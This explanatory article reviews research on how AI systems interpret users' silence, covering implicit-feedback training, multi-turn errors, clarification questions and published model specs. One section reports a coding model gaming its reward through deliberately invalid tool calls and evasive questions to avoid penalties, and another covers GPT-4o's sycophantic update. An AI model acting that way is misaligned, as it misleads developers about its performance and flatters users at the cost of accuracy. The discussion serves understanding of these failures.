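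The researchers describe each trainer with two numbers. Let *a* be how often the trainer stays silent about a move they think is right, *b* how often they stay silent about a move they think is wrong, and *e* how often they misjudge a move. Then

P(silence | right move) = (1 − e) × a + e × b

P(silence | wrong move) = e × a + (1 − e) × b

A trainer who nearly always rewards and seldom punishes might have *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.9. The volunteers misjudged about 8.5% of the moves they responded to. If this trainer errs at the same rate, they stay silent after 17% of right moves and 83% of wrong ones, so one silence multiplies the odds that the move was wrong by about five. Silence from a trainer with the opposite habit is equally strong evidence that the move was right. If *a* and *b* are equal, silence is not evidence either way.

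The researchers built an algorithm, I-SABL, that infers a new trainer's habit. It starts with situations in which rewards and punishments have already made the right move clear, and compares how often the trainer stayed silent after right moves and after wrong ones. It uses the result to interpret silence in the remaining situations, then re-estimates the habit, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. Dogs controlled by I-SABL learned the whole task in fewer moves than dogs whose program ignored silence.

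In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues instead gave silence one fixed meaning. An expert supervised a one-tenth-scale self-driving car and took the controls only when it was driving badly. The researchers counted the car's driving as good enough whenever the expert left it alone, except for the last fifteen steps before each takeover, which they counted as bad. They also trained the car to imitate what the expert did after taking over. The program estimated how bad each action was in each situation, and training pushed that estimate below a threshold for good-enough driving and above it for bad driving.

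Learning from the periods when the expert did not intervene made the car's driving smoother. A method that learned only from the takeovers also stopped hitting walls on a right-hand turn, and it needed less of the expert's help. But its car weaved, because most of its training data was emergency steering. Its final jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the car that also learned from the periods without takeovers and 0.0114 for the human driver. In a simulator, the researchers also varied how readily the expert intervened. When the expert was very passive and almost never intervened, the car failed to learn.

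Both methods assume that the person is watching and can judge. That was reasonable in both cases, because anyone could see which way the rat had come from, and the expert could see the wall. A chat user may read the whole recipe and still be unable to judge the temperature. Loftin and colleagues' formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that trainers misjudge right and wrong moves equally often. Chat users probably overlook wrong temperatures more often than they object to correct ones, since overlooking an error is much easier.

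I-SABL would also have little evidence to learn from in a chat. The dog met the same twelve situations repeatedly, so its program could soon tell which silences had followed right moves, but chat users seldom repeat a question. Spencer and colleagues' treatment of the steps before a takeover applies better to chat. If the user complains about the oven in the sixth message, a developer should stop treating the earlier silences as approval of 200 °C. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and drawing no conclusion from unclear reactions, which would exclude many silences.

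### Rewarding a chatbot for being answered

Developers can look for signs of approval in messages from people who chat for fun and aren't trying to train a model. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several such signals using 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, a chatbot for social conversation. For each signal, they trained a small program to predict from the chatbot's reply whether the user would react in the desired way. The chatbot then drafted twenty replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted chance of that reaction.

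Crowdworkers compared the new replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked 200 replies for unwelcome traits. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What counted as a good sign | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Sought information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
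| User wrote anything back | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User wrote 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| User wrote 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| User wrote 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Selecting replies that people would answer didn't make the chatbot better and seems to have made it more provocative. An angry answer counts as an answer, so a reply that starts an argument can score well. Controversial replies rose from 34 to 49 out of 200, which could partly be chance. The fall to 17 when the researchers selected for joy is more convincing.

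Of these signals, the one in the fourth row comes closest to a missing correction, because it counts a neutral message as approval. Even a calm correction such as "It's a fan oven, so it should be 180" would count. Selecting for this signal made the chatbot friendlier, but it also produced the most questions of any method, and the share of replies that asked for off-topic information rose from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues suggest that slightly irrelevant questions may keep users engaged. Users also have nothing to dispute when a chatbot asks about their weekend, because it hasn't made a claim.

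The crowdworkers judged whether the chatbot's replies were sensible, engaging and friendly, so the study can't show whether such training makes a model less accurate. But it shows that training on signals that seem almost interchangeable, such as a long reply from the user and a cheerful one, can change a chatbot's manners in different ways.

### Learning only from what users write

A developer can avoid guessing what silence means by training on messages that contain a reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, 26.5% were retries with some feedback, 4.8% were unchanged repeats of the request, and 1.25% were praise.

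These users praise so rarely that they seem to be the opposite of the dog trainers, whose silence usually meant "wrong". Silence after a good reply is clearly normal in chat, but the percentages don't show how many dissatisfied users don't complain. Not every new request comes from a satisfied user moving on, either, because the category includes people who substantially reworded their earlier request.

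When a user had given feedback, the researchers had a model rewrite the criticised reply to address it. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of one reply relative to another. When a user had given no feedback, they had the model write 64 new replies to the request. A second model summarised the user's tastes from earlier conversations and used the summary to score the replies. The researchers used the highest and lowest scorers as the training pair, without assuming that the user had liked the original reply.

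Both methods improved the model's replies. OpenAI's o3 model judged each model's replies against the ones ChatGPT had originally given. The untrained model, a small version of Llama, won 32.5% of these comparisons, rising to 52.0% after training on the rewrites and 51.3% after training on the scored replies. Ten human participants also preferred the trained models' replies to the untrained model's in more than 70% of cases.

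But most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had written. When the researchers had the model rewrite the same replies without seeing the feedback, the trained model still had a win rate of 46.3%. Feedback also needed heavy filtering, because some of it was harmful or contradicted the user's own request. Without a filter, training on the rewrites improved the win rate by only 2.5 points. The filter used a reward model, a program that predicts how good people would find a reply, to score each rewrite against the original. It discarded rewrites with lower scores, so a user's complaint affected training only if the resulting rewrite scored at least as high as the original.

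In a separate test on mathematics and science, Jin and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a simulated user pointed out a faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users never missed an error, because the researchers built their comments from solutions in which people had already marked the mistakes. Real students who ask for help with a proof often struggle to spot a faulty step.

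*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from follow-ups without sorting them first. The model computes the probability of each word in its reply, then recomputes it as if the model had already seen the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO only, and the model answers "YES" and adds a short explanation. The user repeats that they wanted only one word. Given this complaint, the explanation becomes much less probable, so training discourages it.

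If the user's next message is about a wine stain on a tablecloth, the probabilities of the recipe's words should barely change and the model learns almost nothing, which is sensible when the subject has changed. A message that builds on the reply is riskier. The question "If it's at 200 °C for eighty minutes, when do the carrots go in?" would make both numbers more probable, so training could reinforce the wrong temperature along with the cooking time, even though the user has only trusted the temperature, not checked it.

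Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a missing reaction as disapproval. Some count a reply as good if the user copies it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that users may like a reply without copying it, and that the chance of this varies from case to case. Someone who asks for a cover letter will probably copy a good one, but someone who asks how to roast a chicken may just read the answer.

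### What a model can't repair alone

If a model could find and fix its own errors, it would lose little when users didn't point them out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by having a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise flawed replies with and without a user's feedback.

They used 1,000 cases from real conversations and 2,000 replies in which they had planted an error, for instance by removing the part of a database command that limits which records it deletes. From the real conversations, they kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded personal preferences such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

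| Replies to revise | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. In a sample of the planted-error cases, the automatic judge's verdicts agreed closely with human annotation (Cohen's kappa was 0.81). For the real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, not far above chance, so the 70% and 89% are rough estimates. The two sets of results still agree in direction. Even a user who says only that something is wrong helps a little, raising the small model's success rate from about 49% to 60% on a smaller set of planted errors.

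The comparison probably understates how much is lost when a user stays silent. Even when the researchers gave the model no feedback, they told it to improve its reply, which signaled that there was something to look for. A model gets no such signal when its user moves on to another topic. On the other hand, every real case came from a user who had spoken up, and the errors that users miss may be different.

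Automatic judges don't make up for the missing feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of two replies in cases where only the revision based on feedback had solved the problem. In the real conversations, it chose the solved version only 34% of the time when the large model had written the revisions and 54% when the small one had. Some of these "solved" replies may not have solved the problem, given the weak agreement with human annotation. But even with planted errors, Gemini chose the large model's corrected reply only 55% of the time.

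The researchers found that automatic judges tend to favour changes of style over changes of substance, and that a model is worse at judging answers to questions where it couldn't have fixed the error itself. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on complaints, since automatic judges scored their models too. For developers, these findings mean that a second model is a poor substitute for a user who objects, because it is more likely to miss errors that the first model can't find. If the user also misses such an error, nothing in the training data marks it as one.

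### Ratings, accepted code and gamed rewards

OpenAI's best-known failure with user reactions involved ratings, not silence. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

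Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in small-scale tests seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It is still a reason to be cautious about training on silence. Users have to form an opinion and click to give a thumbs-up, and even these ratings probably favoured agreeable replies. People have even less reason to object to a reply when it flatters them, so rewarding missing corrections would presumably introduce the same bias. That reward would also apply to the great majority of replies, which nobody rates.

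Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on what programmers do as well as what they write. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

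0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make one only when *p* is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Here a programmer who does nothing hasn't accepted the suggestion. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem of interpreting silence by designing the product so that users have to do something to say yes.

Users' reactions to Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, are less clear-cut. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues collect users' responses, convert them into rewards, update the model, test it and release it again in about five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

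A drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is nearly the same as a drop in corrections. By itself, it could mean that the model made fewer mistakes or that users noticed fewer of them. Replies also arrived about 10% faster, which may have put people in a better mood. The edits that stayed in the code are stronger evidence of fewer mistakes, because programmers have to keep working with their code and often run it, although edits with undiscovered bugs would also stay.

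Composer learned to game its reward at least twice. It sometimes calls tools, for example to read a file, and the engineers originally threw away examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, since those attempts could never earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The model also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, so this habit would have been hard to recognise in any single conversation, but the engineers noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A cooking assistant with the same incentive might ask about the oven, the bird and the number of guests without ever recommending a temperature.

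In both cases, Composer had found ways to act that couldn't be penalized, which is what rewarding the absence of corrections would encourage. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and are less forgiving. Their argument is convincing for failures that users or engineers can see. Users notice when broken calls get no work done, and engineers can see the number of edits fall on a chart. A wrong answer that satisfies its reader leaves neither sign, so it wouldn't be discovered this way.

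Later events can expose some of those answers. *Learning through Discernment* proposes that systems learn from actions such as purchases, since a customer who politely gives up doesn't buy anything. A returned item or a cancelled booking can also reveal a mistake that the customer couldn't see at the time. But this evidence arrives late, and actions are biased signals too, because people may keep a poor product to avoid the nuisance of returning it. Many conversations also don't lead to any action that a developer can observe. For example, the developer of a chatbot has no record of how the chicken turned out.

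## How a model should act on a missing correction

When the user with the fan oven asks about vegetables, the model has to answer, whatever the user thought of the recipe. It can keep using 200 °C, mention that the figure assumes an oven without a fan, or ask what kind of oven the user has. Keeping the figure takes the least effort if it suits the user's oven. If it doesn't, later answers repeat the mistake and the user has more to correct.

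### Building on a wrong guess

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how badly models do when they guess early. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The tasks included writing a Python function and solving a school maths problem. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts one at a time in later messages. A language model played the user.

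The researchers ran more than 200,000 of these simulated conversations with fifteen models. On average, a model scored 39% lower than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

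Laban and colleagues found that models often propose a full answer before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer when new facts arrive. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two models that reason at length before answering wrote replies about a third longer than the others and got lost in conversations just as often.

The simulated user's role did not include objecting to wrong answers. The conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so any attempt the user replied to was wrong, but the reply only supplied another fact. A model that took the missing correction as approval would have been mistaken every time. In real conversations, people also carry on after good answers, but the experiment shows how a model can go wrong by building on an answer nobody has checked.

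Reminders help a little. When the user repeated all the facts in one last message, two OpenAI models recovered about half of the lost score. But an assistant can't know which message will be the last, and repeating the earlier facts in every message recovered less than a third of it.

Newer models still have the problem on some tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that eight models were on average 36 percentage points less accurate when the same task was split across several messages. Accuracy fell by another 8 points if the conversation also included a proposed change that the user rejected, so a model can lose track of what still applies even after a clear "no". In coding, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy throughout. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75–100% of the loss on split maths problems,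 which suggests that developers can train the problem away.

### Finding where a conversation went wrong

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* presents Loci, a method for repairing a conversation after the user has rejected a proposal. The assistant keeps a list of what it has concluded from each exchange. Suppose a traveller wants a flight at 6 p.m. or later, but the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The traveller's rejection of the proposed flight indicates that something is wrong, but not which entry in the list is wrong.

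Loci gives each entry a score, the probability that it has ruled out the flight the traveller wants:

score of an entry = sum of b(x) over all flights x that the entry rules out

Here b(x) is the estimated probability that x is the right flight, given the whole list and the rejection. The calculation is simplest if exactly one entry is wrong, all entries were equally reliable and all flights were equally likely beforehand. Suppose six flights fit everything except the departure time, two fit everything except the price limit, and one fits everything except the ban on stopovers. Under these assumptions, the departure time is the wrong entry with probability 6/9, or 67%.

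The assistant drops an entry with a high score, asks the user about one with a moderate score, and leaves the list unchanged if all the scores are low. Asking takes a turn, but an assistant that drops a correct entry may have to learn it again.

At the highest error rate in tests with planted errors, Loci ranked a wrong entry first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In free-form conversations on four subjects, it needed 46–79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer. But the tests rely on the optimistic assumption that asking about an entry always reveals whether it is right. Loci also runs only after a rejection, so it does nothing when a traveller silently books elsewhere.

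### How often models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted how often people and models ask each other questions. They used logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, where a language model is the assistant, and from MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages and agreed reasonably well with the researchers' labels.

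Language models asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, the same share as the human assistants in MultiWOZ. Users, who have a different role, asked for clarification in 6% of their messages to the models. Shaikh and colleagues compare the models with these users when they conclude that models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification.

The difference in follow-up questions is larger and harder to explain by role. Users sent 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but users in MultiWOZ sent only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user asked for in 45% of their replies, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections, so the comparison is rough. Still, when a model writes a long answer where a person might have asked a question, the user has more to check and more chances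 to overlook an assumption.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a program to predict from the request alone whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or follow up. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a suitable question in about 2% of the cases that called for one. They correctly asked nothing in 96% of the others.

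Telling a small Llama model to ask the user a question whenever the program predicted trouble raised its overall score to 54%, while the unaided models averaged 23%. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because the test cases were chosen using similar programs. Across all of WildChat, the predictions scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so opening requests evidently contain only weak clues about when to ask.

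### What happens when users object

A missing correction would matter less if users could count on a good response when they objected. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this with about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half unsolvable. After each answer, they challenged the model in three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the answer repeated, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" The number 36 was never the right answer to a solvable problem.

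The table shows what happened on the solvable problems. The ranges cover the different challenges.

| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it put right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |

GPT-4o kept nearly all of its right answers but also repeated more than 70% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned between 31% and 43% of its right answers. On the unsolvable problems, Claude gave 36 as the answer 1,127 times after the researchers suggested it, although it looks steady in the table. The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one because the best models made few mistakes on solvable problems, with Claude making only about fifty.

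These challenges, such as "Are you sure?", gave the models little information, unlike "It's a fan oven," which contains a fact the model can use. Users who explain what's wrong can expect better results than these figures show, since feedback helped models fix more errors in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment.

Unreliable responses probably discourage people from objecting. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees stopped giving feedback after repeated basic mistakes. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found that returning users began 10.7% of their sessions by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour, so some people seem to prefer starting again. Neither finding tests the effect directly, and Lachenmaier and colleagues' study had no human users. If the effect is real, though, a model that handles objections badly will receive fewer of them, and its users' silence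 will be weaker evidence of satisfaction.

### When a question is worth asking

A model should ask when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of asking:

p × C > q

Here p is the chance that the model is wrong, C is the loss from the mistake if the model carries on, and q is the loss from asking the question. The rule assumes the answer will settle whether the model is wrong.

In the earlier invented example, after one silence, there was a 21% chance that the user was dissatisfied. Suppose the model has made a mistake in exactly those cases, and a question takes half a minute to read and answer. If the mistake wastes ten minutes, the expected loss is 2.1 minutes and the question is worth asking. If it wastes half a minute, the expected loss is about six seconds and the model should carry on. The expected loss equals the time taken by the question when the mistake wastes about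 2.4 minutes.

Across a hundred conversations, asking about the ten-minute mistake would take 50 minutes of users' time and save 210. But 79 of the hundred users would be answering a question they didn't need, and they might find the model tiresome.

A mistake does more harm as the model builds on it. A wrong oven temperature spoils one dish at first, but it spoils the whole dinner once the model has based a timetable on it for the carrots, the potatoes and the crumble. The best time to ask about the oven is before the model writes the timetable.

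The chance of a mistake depends on what the user could see. A user who has gone on to the shopping list has probably checked that the meal is for twelve, so the model needn't ask about that. But users who haven't thought of the missing fan will be content with the recipe until they eat the meal, so the model should also count those cases in p.

Whether an answer reveals the mistake depends on how the question is worded. Someone who has never heard that fan ovens need a lower setting will say "yes" to "Is 200 °C all right?" but can easily answer "Does your oven have a fan?" If only a share r of the answers would reveal the mistake, the rule becomes r × p × C > q. When r is one half, the question is still worth asking about the ten-minute mistake, but the break-even point rises to 4.8 minutes.

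### Ways to check without stopping the conversation

A model doesn't have to choose between silence and an interruption.

| What the model does | Example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds silently | "Put the carrots in after forty minutes." | The mistake is cheap or easy to see |
| States the assumption | "I'm assuming your oven has no fan. Put the carrots in after forty minutes." | The user could spot the mistake if they knew about the assumption |
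| Offers a choice | "Is it a fan oven or an ordinary one?" | The mistake is costly and depends on something only the user knows |
| Requires confirmation | "This order is for twelve people and you can't cancel it. Shall I place it?" | The step is hard to undo |

Stating the assumption takes only as much of the user's time as reading it does. Suppose that this is three seconds, that half of the users with a fan oven notice the statement and correct it, and that a direct question takes thirty seconds but always prevents the mistake. With a 21% chance of a mistake, the model should proceed silently if the mistake would waste less than about half a minute, state its assumption if it would waste up to about four minutes, and ask if it would waste more. The share of users who notice is a guess, though about half of the students in Galantucci and Roberts's experiment seem to have noticed the stray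 messages.

Some of the wrong answers models give already include a warning. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' study, the share of wrong answers to unsolvable problems that mentioned the difficulty ranged from 42% (Phi-4) to 70% (Claude). A user who relied on these warnings would therefore miss many of the problems.

The model can sometimes give both answers, as in "200 °C, or 180 with a fan". This works well for a single unknown, but if the model also did it for the size of the bird, the stuffing and the altitude, the reply would be long and the user would probably skim it.

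For a user who dislikes disagreeing, a question that offers a choice, such as "Is your oven fan or ordinary?", is better than "Is that all right?" Answering "no" would sound like a criticism, but neither "fan" nor "ordinary" contradicts the model. The question should also offer "I'm not sure" as an option, since some users won't know what kind of oven they have.

When a model needs permission, it should wait for the user to answer the question it asked. If the user asks about something else, such as wine, the model can answer and then ask for permission again.

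### The case against asking often

A question interrupts the user and makes them do work they may have wanted the model to do. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite Madge and colleagues (2025), who found that language models tend to ask more clarification questions than people, who usually give up after one or two. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that models ask more as a conversation goes on. This seems to conflict with Shaikh and colleagues' finding that models rarely ask, but a model's behaviour may depend heavily on the task and its instructions. A developer who tells a model to ask more could easily end up with one that asks too much.

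According to the same review of earlier work, models also often ask generic questions that miss the source of the trouble, while users prefer specific questions that fit the context. This is a stronger argument against asking "Did I understand you correctly?" than against asking about the oven.

People who are asked questions often may also learn to answer "yes" without reading. We don't have direct evidence of how often chatbot users do this, although the customer in the Australian insurance call agreed to a question he had probably misheard. Suppose 80% of the users affected by a ten-minute mistake would say "yes" out of habit. The question would then save 0.42 minutes on average but take half a minute, so the model would do better not to ask. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 76% of the affected users answer out of habit.

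A user who has confirmed ten trivial details may confirm a payment out of habit, when a mistake could do more harm. If so, each unnecessary question makes the user less likely to consider a later, important one carefully. This is a good reason for a model to state minor assumptions and ask for confirmation only before steps that are hard to undo.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

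*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. By this account, a model should use a person's history to adjust its replies but not overgeneralise from it. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary. It should also check with the person when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection.

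In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) tied clarifying questions to risk, telling models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions as appropriate. It gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop."

Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that is closely related to silence. A model may predict what a user would eventually decide, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. By this principle, even if someone who hasn't objected to a plan may well be about to agree to it, the model still has to let them do so. Under another provision, models should control the side effects of their actions unless the user explicitly overrides this, so a user's silence doesn't count as an override.

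Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and it directly shapes Claude's training. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Emphasising character presumably leaves more to the model's judgement when a user says nothing.

None of these principles addresses silence, so a model has to use more general guidance to work out what a missing correction permits. Neither company promises that its models will always get this right. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude in *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

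### Assumptions, memories and permission

A model can use silence to support three things: a working assumption for the current conversation, a belief about the user stored in memory, and permission to act. The decision rule shows why each needs stronger evidence than the one before. The costs in the table are invented, and the last column gives the chance of error above which a half-minute question is worth asking.

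| What the model would infer from silence | Cost of a mistake | Acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| For this dinner, assume an oven without a fan | 1 minute | 50% |
| Remember that the user's oven has no fan | 20 minutes over many recipes | 2.5% |
| Order food for twelve without asking | 1 hour | 0.8% |

If silence leaves a 21% chance of error, it is good enough evidence for the working assumption but far too weak for the other two. The working assumption is also easy to revise. If the user mentions a fan three messages later, the model can recalculate the temperatures and say so.

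A stored belief can affect later conversations without the user knowing it exists. For example, a model might use a stored belief about the user's oven months later to choose a temperature for bread. If it doesn't mention the oven, the user has nothing to correct. A statement such as "my oven has no fan" is good evidence for a lasting belief, but repeated silence isn't, because the user may have overlooked the same assumption each time.

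A model should take even more care with a user's tastes than with facts. A user who accepts a quick recipe on a busy evening hasn't said they always want quick recipes. The model could ask "Shall I remember that you like quick dinners?", or remember only that the user accepted a quick recipe on that date.

Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, proposes a related safeguard for people who build software with AI: a ledger of constraints that the user has confirmed. Sato checked the documentation of twelve existing mechanisms, including automatic memory features, against four requirements for such a ledger and found that none met all four. Some may do better in practice than their documentation suggests. The proposal still needs testing with users, but a visible list would at least let people correct a mistaken assumption before the model relies on it.

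A model needs the strongest evidence before it assumes permission, because the user may have no chance to correct it afterwards. Even in the most favourable of the earlier invented examples, where 90% of dissatisfied users speak up, there is still a 4% chance that a silent user is dissatisfied. That is about five times the acceptable chance of error for the food order. A model that has planned a meal for twelve can fill the basket while the user asks about wine, but it should wait for a "yes" before it pays.
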